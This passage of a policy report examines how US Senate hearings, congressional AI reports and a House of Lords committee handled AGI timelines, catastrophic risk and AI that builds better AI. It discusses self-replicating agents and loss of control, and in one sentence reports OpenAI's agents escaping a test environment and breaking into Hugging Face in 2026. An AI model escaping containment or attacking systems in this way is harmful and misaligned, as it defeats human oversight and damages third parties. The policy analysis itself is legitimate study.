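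The later Olympiad result weakens part of her case. OpenAI trained a custom model for the 2024 contest but not for the 2025 one, so specialised training was no longer necessary for top performance at this task. The result does not affect her point about control. Her demand for records of training data would become more important if AI systems wrote more of the material used to train their successors, although she did not discuss that possibility.

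Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, argued mainly for binding rules and called voluntary self-regulation a myth. His example was Facebook's 2018 decision to show fewer viral videos, which left a gap for TikTok to fill. He warned senators that lobbyists would come at the last minute to change every "shall" in a bill to "may". He wanted companies to be liable for their products and to put hard-to-remove markers in AI-generated content.

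Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter much. He said he had met hundreds of computer scientists working to prevent human extinction at conferences run by Stuart Russell, and they wanted almost the same laws as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels for AI content. This is a good argument for acting before experts agree about timing, but it works less well for automated AI research. Labels on AI content would do nothing about a model that a company uses only to build its next model, and licensing would help only if it covered unreleased models.

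Toner made the proposal most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In her written testimony, she asked Congress to make developers of high-stakes systems disclose their "internal deployments", meaning their own use of their models, along with their safety tests and training data. None of the main proposals in 2023 had clearly required this. When she spoke, she shortened the list to "transparency requirements", and no senator asked what these included.

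### What senators asked, and what they learned about secrecy

Senators of both parties were friendly to the witnesses and hostile to the companies. Hawley said the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a large financial interest in their optimistic predictions. He said the subcommittee could now start to test them. He and Blumenthal had drafted a framework for a law with licensing, an independent oversight body, liability and labels for AI content. Harris and Saunders endorsed parts of it.

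Senators mostly asked about harms they could already see. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about journalism and election deepfakes. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted a privacy law first, but also asked how intelligence differs from the ability to act. Toner answered that companies were turning chatbots into agents. These were still basic, she said, but companies might one day ask an agent to greatly increase a sum of money by running a business. She did not mention agents that do research.

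Kennedy, whose questioning in 2023 had prompted Altman's example of a self-copying model, again asked what a licence would be for. Harris compared it to a doctor's licence and said a company would lose it for breaking a code of conduct that barred its systems from harming people or discriminating. Kennedy said that the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about, and that he often did not either.

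Durbin doubted that government could regulate an industry whose technology it could not match. Mitchell suggested placing government experts inside companies under confidentiality agreements, though she noted that these experts would be giving up million-dollar pay packages. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about a new agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreement but had not seen its terms.

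The questions about company secrecy revealed less than the hearing's title suggested. Blumenthal asked Harris whether secrecy had increased at every company, and Harris talked about layoffs and weaker election policies. Hawley read out Altman's assurance that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner said it was a fair description of the company's activities, but that the real issues were how much testing was enough and who decided.

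Blumenthal asked her for examples of companies putting profit ahead of safety rules. She chose two that journalists had already reported, because she was still bound by confidentiality. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a voice assistant the day before a rival Google event, amid staff concerns that it had not fully kept its safety commitments. Her testimony gave these reports more authority but revealed little that was new.

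### Protection for whistleblowers

Saunders gave one reason why insiders say so little. When he resigned, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. He attached to his testimony an open letter from current and former AI company employees. The letter asked companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not retaliate against staff who went public after those channels failed.

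Mitchell said that workers had nobody to call for advice and could face a rich company's lawyers alone. In her written testimony she called existing protections "virtually meaningless" because a company can fire someone and give another reason. Toner said that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but much of what worried AI employees was legal. Saunders therefore wanted protection for people who report serious risks to society, and a government office that could understand the reports.

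That change matters especially for self-improvement, because an employee who saw a company hand its research to AI systems faster than anyone could check the systems' work might have had no breach of the law to report.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. MeriTalk listed Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, who had all questioned the insiders, among the co-sponsors. Grassley's complaint about restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, matches Saunders's account. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

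### How far to trust the insiders

The senators had chosen four critics, all of whom, according to Blumenthal, had left AI companies over safety concerns. The panel included nobody who had stayed and thought the precautions adequate, which seriously limits what the hearing can establish about how typical the witnesses' experiences were. This selection matters less for the AGI dates, because company leaders with the opposite interests had also given short estimates. But critics and executives came from the same small industry and may have shared its enthusiasms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

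Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the hearing, and his evidence about o1 came from a public announcement. He was better placed than most people to interpret it, but he was not reporting what he had seen himself. His account of OpenAI's security and exit agreements has aged better because it described particular events that the company could confirm or deny.

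By December 2026, more than two years into Toner's one-to-three-year range, there was still no AGI by the OpenAI definition that Saunders used, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Saunders's earliest date was still nine months away. Progress had been especially fast in his former line of work. According to Kokotajlo, AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies. That makes the short estimates look more reasonable than they did in 2024, though writing code is only part of research, which is itself only part of the economy.

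Saunders's warning to senators that OpenAI was not ready for systems that could carry out cyberattacks on their own has also partly come true. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she testified alongside Saunders.

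## Why did Congress's own reports of 2024 say so little about it?

Two groups in Congress published reports on AI in 2024. In a 31-page roadmap issued in May, four senators asked committees to define AGI and to judge how likely and how dangerous it was. In December, a House task force published 273 pages of findings and recommendations, mostly arranged by policy area. Neither group addressed the possibility that AI systems would build better AI systems. Both had organised their work in ways that left little room for the subject, but another, simpler reason is that hardly anyone had asked Congress to consider it.

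### The forum behind the Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young) drew its roadmap from the nine AI Insight Forums of autumn 2023, held with more than 150 experts. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with long-term risk. In his opening remarks, Schumer, the majority leader, set aside an hour for the risks and another for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He mentioned the push to build AGI, or a super-intelligent AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god". He asked what the next breakthrough might be, how many more stood between ChatGPT and superintelligence, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did, but he did not ask whether AI systems might make some of those breakthroughs themselves.

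Several of the 17 guests could have raised recursive self-improvement. Aleksander Madry was head of preparedness at OpenAI, which tested its o1 model for self-improvement the following year. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell also attended. The opening summary of *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) describes a "trajectory of accelerating advances", starting from GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, which could not reliably count to ten. People alone could have produced this acceleration. Bourgon wrote that truly intelligent machines, if they shared human interests, would let people automate discovery and technological development. He presented this as the great benefit of AI, but did not apply it to AI research.

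Other guests thought the whole discussion was overblown. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data. He warned senators in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that such predictions could lead to misguided rules and hold back useful applications. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, noted in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose, uncertain claims. Casado's firm had money in the industry, but his complaint about data was fair when applied to self-improvement, because nobody at the 2023 hearings had given senators a measurement of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

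The senators had to condense a morning's argument at the forum into one paragraph of the roadmap, and they did not try to settle it. They wrote that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophic and existential risks, and mostly agreed on the need for more research. Several guests had also argued that work on present harms would build the institutions needed for later ones. Without a transcript, this paragraph is the only official account of what people said.

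### What the senators wrote about AGI

The roadmap, published on 15 May 2024, covers more of the vocabulary of long-term risk than the hearings might lead one to expect. A search of its full text gives these counts:

| Search term | Count | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | 6 | The national security section |
| "general intelligence" | 1 | The same section, where the senators spell out "AGI" |
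| "doomsday" | 2 | The introduction and the summary of the December forum |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | The summary of the December forum |
| "existential" | 1 | The same sentence as "catastrophic" |
| "loss of control" | 0 | |
| "self-improv" | 0 | |

Bourgon had predicted a "loss-of-control scenario" in his statement to the forum, but the senators did not adopt the phrase. They used "catastrophic" and "existential" only to report what guests had discussed. They asked for action on only one idea from this list, AGI.

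The senators asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen and continue intelligence agencies' existing monitoring of the AI that rival countries were developing, including AGI. They also wrote that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI meant or on the threshold for reaching it, so they encouraged committees to define it better with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base a policy on the results.

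This was a sensible way for four politicians to handle a dispute among experts, since it committed them to finding out more without taking a side. But they named no committee and set no deadline. The order of the tasks was also a problem, because policy would depend on an analysis of AGI, and the analysis would depend on a definition that people had argued about for years.

A committee that carried out the whole request could still have missed recursive self-improvement, because it does not require AGI. A company could have handed most of its research to a narrower AI system while the committee waited for evidence of AGI.

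### The parts of the roadmap that came closest

The senators were enthusiastic about AI that does science. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI to reach at least $32 billion a year, a figure from an earlier national commission, and suggested using some of the money for "Grand Challenge" programmes, including AI applications that would fundamentally change how people do science, engineering or medicine. They also supported a testbed where AI and autonomous laboratories would help discover new materials. In the same list, they asked for work on designing AI software and hardware together. This was the closest they came to discussing the feedback loop, and they treated each part of it as something to fund. In their sections on risk, they did not consider what might happen if AI changed AI research too.

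Their proposals on risk could still have been useful. They encouraged committees to consider rules that depended on a system's capabilities, took account of long-term as well as short-term risks, and changed as research advanced. They also encouraged committees to look for a substitute measure where tests could not measure a capability directly. Applied to AI research, such rules might have required a company to test how much of its researchers' work a model could do, or to report a rough substitute such as the share of experiments the model ran without help.

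The senators asked companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked committees to work out when to require an evaluation "pre-deployment". They did not define deployment, so it is unclear whether the rule would have covered models that companies kept for their own research. It would have if deployment included internal use, but not if it meant only release to customers.

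Long-term risk also took up little of the document. The section on supporting innovation runs from page 5 to page 9, while the request about AGI is a single paragraph. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, nevertheless welcomed the senators' recognition of risks from AGI. According to Frazier's *The Road to Regulating AI* (2024), others criticised the roadmap for its focus on innovation and its lack of detail. Both reactions are reasonable, because the senators had put AGI on the agenda of the Senate's committees, but in terms that any committee could ignore.

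### The House task force and its report

The House set up its own group in February 2024, with 12 members from each party appointed by Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The members consulted more than 100 experts and published their report on 17 December. It contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), a summary by the Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists in universities and industry.

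The association thought the report similar to the Senate roadmap. The report offered less on long-term risk, though, and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic risks from AI, complained about this on the day of publication. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024) that the word "catastrophic" appeared once in 273 pages, in a footnote, and that the task force's members had not discussed advanced AI agents escaping human control.

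The footnote became the best-known part of this complaint, and the Center repeated it three weeks later in an opinion article, *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025). A count of one word is weak evidence by itself, because a report can discuss a catastrophe without using the word. The task force did discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, any of which could cause a catastrophe. Green-Lowe objected that the members had implicitly assumed AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in building such weapons. That is his inference from what they left unsaid, and a defender of the report could read the same pages as a judgement about the AI systems of 2024.

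His point about control matters more here. The task force recommended that people keep meaningful control of nuclear weapons, and the Center for AI Policy supported this. The task force therefore accepted that some decisions are too dangerous to leave to a machine. But on Green-Lowe's account, it applied this concern only to a use of AI and did not consider whether people might lose control of the AI systems themselves.

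Neither Green-Lowe's statement nor the opening of the Center's later article mentions AI that does AI research, although the article says that AI development was "accelerating rapidly" and that new systems were appearing every few months. The Center existed to warn Congress about catastrophic AI, so if it did not list self-improvement among the report's gaps, the members' own silence is less surprising. Senators had heard little more about it from their witnesses in 2023 and September 2024. Experts may have told the task force something different in private, but its critics' priorities suggest that self-improvement was still a minor topic in Washington at the end of 2024.

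### How the design worked against the subject

The task force's job was to set out the regulatory standards and actions that Congress needed to take, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Obernolte described the resulting report as a roadmap to "safeguard consumers" and encourage investment and innovation, in a statement included in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). A company that uses an unreleased model to develop its next model has no consumers for that work, so a group that starts from consumer protection would have no particular reason to look inside the company.

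The members also favoured regulation by sector, which the law firm DLA Piper highlighted in the title of its analysis, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Under this approach, the agencies that already regulate medicine or banking also regulate AI in those fields. Several of the report's chapters follow the same division, including those on healthcare, financial services and agriculture. AI research has no regulator of its own, so this division made automated AI research easy to overlook. But the members could still have put a paragraph on it in the chapters on national security or on research and standards.

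Another principle was that policymakers should identify whether an issue was new to AI. Green-Lowe quoted with approval the members' acknowledgment that some risks were "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". Such a test is meant to avoid writing new law for old problems, such as fraud committed with a chatbot. Self-improvement would seem to pass easily. Companies have long used computers to design better computers, but no earlier machine could take over the whole job of designing its successor.

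The test could still have led members to leave the subject out if they applied it only to capabilities that AI already had. In December 2024 no system could run a research programme. A member who asked what was new about AI that year would have found deepfakes and chatbots, and might reasonably have left self-improving systems for later. It is unknown whether any member reasoned this way.

The task force also chose to proceed in steps. Its members thought it "unreasonable to expect Congress to enact legislation this year" that would settle AI policy permanently, according to Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*. A good argument for this approach is that AI changes quickly, early laws are likely to get details wrong, and legislators can correct small mistakes more easily than large ones.

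The argument assumes that Congress will have time to notice a problem and respond before it gets much worse. For self-improvement, that depends on r, which in Forethought's model shows whether better AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI quality takes a year. If r is 0.5, an eightfold gain takes seven years, during which voters elect at least three new Congresses, and legislating in steps should work well enough. If r is 2, the same gain takes about 26 months, a little longer than one two-year Congress, and the next eightfold gain takes just over nine months. Because r is so uncertain, the members could not have known whether small steps would be fast enough. Self-improvement is one of the few AI issues for which they might be too slow.

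The reports could also have addressed the subject while taking an incremental approach. A modest first step would have been to ask companies how much of their research their own models were doing. That would have restricted nobody, and the answers would have helped later Congresses decide whether to do more. Toner had asked senators for something similar in September.

### Agreement between the parties

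DLA Piper described the report as the consensus-driven work of an equally divided group. Campus Technology's *Congressional Task Force Releases Recommendations for AI Governance* (2025) quotes one member as saying that, despite "the wide spectrum of political views" on the task force, the report reflected a shared vision of protecting people and supporting innovation. Groups that need consensus tend to leave out what they disagree about, and the December forum had shown that experts were deeply divided over long-term risk.

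The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Long-term risk did not clearly divide the parties in 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley, from opposite parties, had worked on it together. The Senate working group had two members from each party and needed agreement as much as the task force did. Its roadmap still covered AGI by asking for a study, which sceptics and believers could both support. The House members could have done the same.

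A more important difference between the two groups may be how they gathered their evidence. The senators had devoted one of their nine forums to long-term risk and invited 17 experts to it, so leaving the subject out of their report would have looked odd. The other group organized its chapters by policy area, so it had no such pressure to discuss long-term risk unless it gave the subject a chapter.

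The report's timing could also have made the members less ambitious, though there is no evidence that the November election result changed what they wrote about long-term risk. They had been at work since February. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the report appeared as Republicans were preparing to take full control of Congress and the White House. Any recommendation would therefore go to a new Congress with different priorities.

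### Praise for the report, and the case for leaving the subject out

*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen reactions within three days. Business groups liked the report's approach. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, said the findings closely matched the Chamber's call for "a sector-specific, risk-based approach". The statement also praised the task force's members for recognising the benefits of AI, including those for small businesses.

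Crenshaw was defending a method of regulation and did not argue that self-improvement was unworthy of attention, but his method suggests a case for leaving it out. Regulators who deal with a particular industry can see how people use AI there, who gets hurt and whether existing law already covers the harm, and can then write a rule that fits. Nobody could do this for self-improvement in 2024, because it had no agreed definition, no reliable measurement and no example of the harm. Casado's warning about rules without data would have applied. Members could also have argued that 15 chapters on existing problems were a better use of their time, since OpenAI had rated the self-improvement risk of its newest model as low.

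This is a strong argument against regulating self-improvement in 2024, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving the subject out of the reports. Because there was no definition or data, the reports had reason to ask for both, as the senators had done for AGI. It is also easier to agree on a measurement before companies and campaigners know who will look bad in the results.

Critics on the other side pointed to different omissions. Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thought the report was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration". She credited the members with describing bias, discrimination and job losses, but found few meaningful recommendations for dealing with them. Yaron Litwin, an executive at a digital parenting app company, told Fox News that the report seemed "more business-friendly than not"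 and that people needed faster and stronger protections.

Brennan and Green-Lowe both said that the task force's members had described risks without proposing enough to reduce them, though Brennan wanted more action on existing harms and Green-Lowe on possible future harms. Green-Lowe proposed a new federal agency, a Frontier AI Administration with the power to issue regulations. He still called the report a landmark and endorsed its support for AI standards and evaluations. Neither he nor Brennan treated the report as a failure, and the task force's members called it a first step.

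The task force did not assess the argument for self-improvement, so neither believers nor sceptics can cite its report as a judgement in their favour. A House of Lords committee that reported the same year examined catastrophic and existential risk directly and gave reasons for doubting that either was near.

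## Why did the House of Lords committee doubt a near-term catastrophe?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) that AI was not likely to cause a catastrophe within three years, and that fears for human survival were exaggerated. Existing systems lacked abilities that a catastrophe seemed to require, and most of the committee's evidence suggested that this would not change quickly. Members also suspected that talk of distant dangers suited the largest AI companies. Unlike the two groups in Congress, they considered whether AI would help to build better AI. They thought some of this might happen, but did not work out what it would mean for their forecasts.

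### The inquiry and its thresholds

Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the 13-member committee, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was its specialist adviser. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. Members chose large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a manageable case study of generative AI. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September records that Stowell opened the first hearing by saying they wanted to look at "the here and now" and the next three years.

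These limits affected the committee's answer, because predictions of danger from a different kind of system, or of danger in 2030, were strictly speaking outside the inquiry's scope.

To decide what counted as a catastrophe, the committee borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of serious risks to the country:

| Level | Minor | Limited | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
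|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–17 | 18–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Economic damage | Millions of pounds | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |

Members expected the most immediate security harms, such as cyberattacks, terrorist propaganda and disinformation, to be minor to moderate. They thought language models would mostly make existing crimes easier and not create new kinds of danger.

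The committee was inconsistent about what counted as catastrophic. In the chapter on risk, it described a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, but its conclusion referred to thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe by the chapter's definition, but would not contradict the committee's forecast as worded.

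The committee assessed existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life, separately from catastrophic risk. To show the scale, it cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event. These figures are far above its threshold for a catastrophe, so a disaster could kill a million people and count as catastrophic but not existential.

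### Two paragraphs on AI that improves AI

In its chapter on trends, the committee wrote that some model development might be automated by "using AI to build AI", which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. It thought this could significantly speed up parts of the work, though with less human involvement. Chan and colleagues later worried about the same loss of human involvement.

The footnote to this paragraph is more dramatic than the text. It cites Tom Davidson's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), which argues that AI systems able to replace a laboratory's staff might develop vastly superhuman successors in under a year. It also cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a less alarming route in which many specialised tools automate AI research, rather than a single machine rewriting itself. A footnote to the previous paragraph, on sudden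 leaps in capability, cites an article on "takeoff speeds", or how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

So the committee or its staff had found the argument for an intelligence explosion, an argument that had hardly come up in Congress. But members did not describe Davidson's claim or say whether they believed it. They ended the chapter by advising the country to prepare for "heightened technological turbulence".

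The committee returned to self-improvement in its chapter on risk, under the heading of destructive cyber tools. It imagined future models as parts of systems capable of "autonomous self-improvement and a degree of replication". Such agents might move around the internet with little supervision, break into computers, use payment systems and produce "snowball effects" by improving themselves. The committee wrote that recent research suggested these capabilities did not yet exist, but that developers were making progress on the components and a leap was possible.

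The committee relied partly on *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Megan Kinniment and colleagues. The researchers tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, and found that the agents managed only the easiest tasks. They also warned that their tests could not rule out more capable agents in the next generation of models. The results were good evidence that the agents of 2023 could not survive on their own online, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because an agent that cannot copy itself to a rented server might still help a company's researchers train a better model.

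The committee discussed automated AI research and self-improvement separately, treating the first as a business trend and the second as something a hacking tool might do. It mentioned neither when it discussed existential risk.

### The missing path to catastrophe

Members considered three routes to catastrophe among the most plausible: a model helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, the cyber tools just described, and the failure of a model connected to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Most of the evidence suggested that these were less likely within three years but nobody should rule them out, particularly as new models appeared and more developers made theirs freely available.

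Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie then asked Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, how anyone would see a catastrophe coming, and mentioned the indicators that exist for pandemics. McLean replied that there could be no such indicators yet for the catastrophic AI risks, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps from the present to the disaster. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 28 November, she contrasted this with a case of swine flu from the day before, saying she could set out in very specific detail what would have to happen for it to become a pandemic.

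McLean expected the new AI Safety Institute to describe what might go wrong and how to measure it. She wanted properly designed experiments that other scientists could reproduce, and said this part of science did not yet have a tradition of them. OpenAI similarly wrote to the committee that scientific measurements of the risks from the most advanced systems were "still nascent".

Two other witnesses compared AI with industries that already manage the risk of rare disasters. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, said engineers design aviation software so that they can find a fault quickly. He did not think anyone could yet analyse language models in this way. Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate in July, said a nuclear regulator makes the operator prove that a plant's design is safe enough before building starts. He doubted AI developers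 could guarantee even that a system would not replicate itself. His research group had found that adding a meaningless string of characters or an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower could make a model answer questions its developers had trained it to refuse.

The committee's conclusions closely follow this evidence. It judged catastrophe possible but "not likely within three years". It found no warning indicators for "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities" leading to catastrophe, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". It saw no cause for panic but said the gap deserved sober consideration.

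The phrase about rapid escalation was the committee's own. Fraser had asked about warning indicators in general, and McLean's answer would apply equally to risk that builds slowly. The committee's phrase describes something very like an intelligence explosion, though members did not explain what would make capabilities escalate.

The investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, had given the committee one possible cause. He said that the computing power available to a given model had grown 100-million-fold in ten years and might grow by as much as another million-fold in the next ten. Million-fold growth over ten years, at a steady rate, is about fourfold a year, or 63-fold over the committee's three years. When asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said it was underhyped, because people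 are bad at thinking in exponentials.

Hogarth attributed this growth to companies investing more because they expected to earn more. His forecast did not depend on AI doing research. If automated research added to the growth, progress would be faster than he predicted. The committee quoted his forecast of "breath-taking capabilities" in its chapter on trends but did not use it when estimating how soon an existential risk might arise.

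### What witnesses thought about human extinction

The main exchange took place on 19 September 2023, the same day LeCun told US senators that language models could not really plan. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models, spoke first. The committee later quoted him as saying he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models".

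His full answer, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), was narrower. Speaking only about language models, he said he saw no strong existential risk that would justify a national response comparable to those for nuclear proliferation or climate change. He acknowledged that people had proposed other existential risks from AI, some involving superintelligence, and said he would not try to cover them all.

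Russell said he would not completely disagree about the language models of the time. He thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that researchers were still working out where it fitted. In his view, the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can look 60 or more moves ahead, but for a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning at several levels, for example by deciding to attend a House of Lords committee meeting and only later working out which foot to move first.

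The committee reported Russell's point about planning and his remark that he could not say "with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" to solve such problems. It left out his statements that many research groups were making rapid progress on planning and that some of his distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years in which to decide what to do. Russell called himself a little more conservative than these colleagues, so it was reasonable to quote his own view. Five years from that hearing also fell outside the committee's main period. But the committee went on to make a ten-year forecast, and the omitted remarks were highly relevant to it.

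The committee also had evidence from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who wrote that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential risk would require. Owen Larter of Microsoft expected AI safety to mature further in the coming years. In some surveys, people in the industry estimated a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while other respondents thought such developments unlikely and were not concerned.

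Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, raised a more basic objection, which the committee did not use. He told the first hearing that no form of universal intelligence could ever dominate, and that human intelligence was only one form among others. If he is right, it makes little sense to place human intelligence and superintelligence on a single scale. But he gave the committee little argument for this view, and recursive self-improvement would require only skill at AI research, not universal intelligence.

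From this evidence, the committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. None of the witnesses it quoted had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe. The closest figure was the survey estimate for human-level intelligence, which supports the committee's conclusion. If the chance of human-level intelligence by 2035 is 10%, and one in five such systems would lead to an existential disaster, the risk from those systems is 2%. But the one in five is an invented number, and the committee's chapter gives no basis for a better one.

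The committee's scenario also made a long delay easier to believe. It began with "hyper intelligent AI" that people gradually built into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, until they lost control. The committee did not explain where this AI would come from or how quickly it might arrive, the two points on which automated AI research could change the forecast. It had cited Davidson's argument that the step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems could take less than a year, but it neither accepted nor rebutted that argument in this section of its report.

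### Turning the words into percentages

UK intelligence analysts use a probability yardstick that gives fixed meanings to phrases such as "highly likely". The committee used several of the same phrases, but it never mentioned the scale or said that it was following it. The "yardstick" in its risk chapter is the National Risk Register, which it used to describe how bad an event would be. The percentages below therefore show what its words would mean to an analyst, and not necessarily what members intended:

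| Committee's judgement | Meaning on the yardstick |
|---|---|
| A "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in capability | 40% to just under 50% |
| A "remote chance" of existential risks materialising, with no period given | 5% or less |
| "Almost certain" that they will not occur within three years | Leaves a chance of 5% or less |
| "Highly likely" that they will not materialise within a decade | Leaves a chance of roughly 10–20% |

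The committee put all three judgements in one sentence, but they are not all consistent. The judgements for three years and for a decade agree, since a 5% risk every three years adds up to about 16% over ten. The "remote chance" contradicts the judgement for a decade, because if existential disaster has at most a 5% chance of ever happening, it cannot have a 10–20% chance of happening in the next ten years.

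The simplest explanation is that members were using ordinary English, in which "highly likely" can mean 98%. Their verdict that catastrophe was "not likely" supports this reading. That phrase is not on the yardstick, but the nearest term, "unlikely", means 25–35%. A committee that expected a one-in-three chance of thousands of deaths within three years would hardly have written that there was no cause for panic.

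The ambiguity still matters because a minister could read the committee's words as a reason to relax or as a description of an intolerable danger, depending on the percentage the minister had in mind. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year. Russell's example of nuclear regulation was a power station that must show a failure rate of one in ten million years. A 1% annual risk is about 100,000 times higher, and the harm would be far greater than from one failed reactor. Even a 2% chance over the decade would mean an annual risk about 20,000 times higher than in his example. Members could have avoided the ambiguity by adding numbers, or by saying that they had too little evidence to give any.

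### Regulatory capture and the call to rebalance

The committee was harshest in the report's summary, where it wrote that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". In the milder section on existential risk, members hoped that such concerns would decline as people understood the technology better, and said that the government still had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

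The committee's worry about regulatory capture may help explain the stronger wording. Capture happens when rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The committee thought this could result from lobbying, groupthink, or officials who knew too little about AI and relied on a narrow group of industry experts. It reported concern that people focused on catastrophic risk were dominating the debate, and that many of them had developed the models in question.

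Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm, made the accusation most bluntly, warning against letting large AI companies set up a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, similarly feared that established companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Lawrence spoke of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", but immediately added that there were serious points about security and bad actors using models. The committee quoted his warning without this qualification.

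The argument has some force, because a licence costing millions of pounds would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt OpenAI or Google, so a large company might gain from exaggerating the danger. But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false, and people who played the danger down had motives too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, Blunsom's employer sells language models, and Larter worked for Microsoft. The committee recognised early in its risk chapter that organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk, but it then wrote much more about those who might emphasise it.

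Its recommendations on capture were more even-handed, as they would guard against groupthink among sceptics as well as believers. It wanted the government and regulators to expose their policies to systematic challenge, train officials in the technology, and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. Stowell also challenged McLean's proposal that staff should move between regulators and the companies they regulate. McLean accepted that this could lead to capture, but thought the shortage of expertise was serious enough that regulators should find a way to manage the risk.

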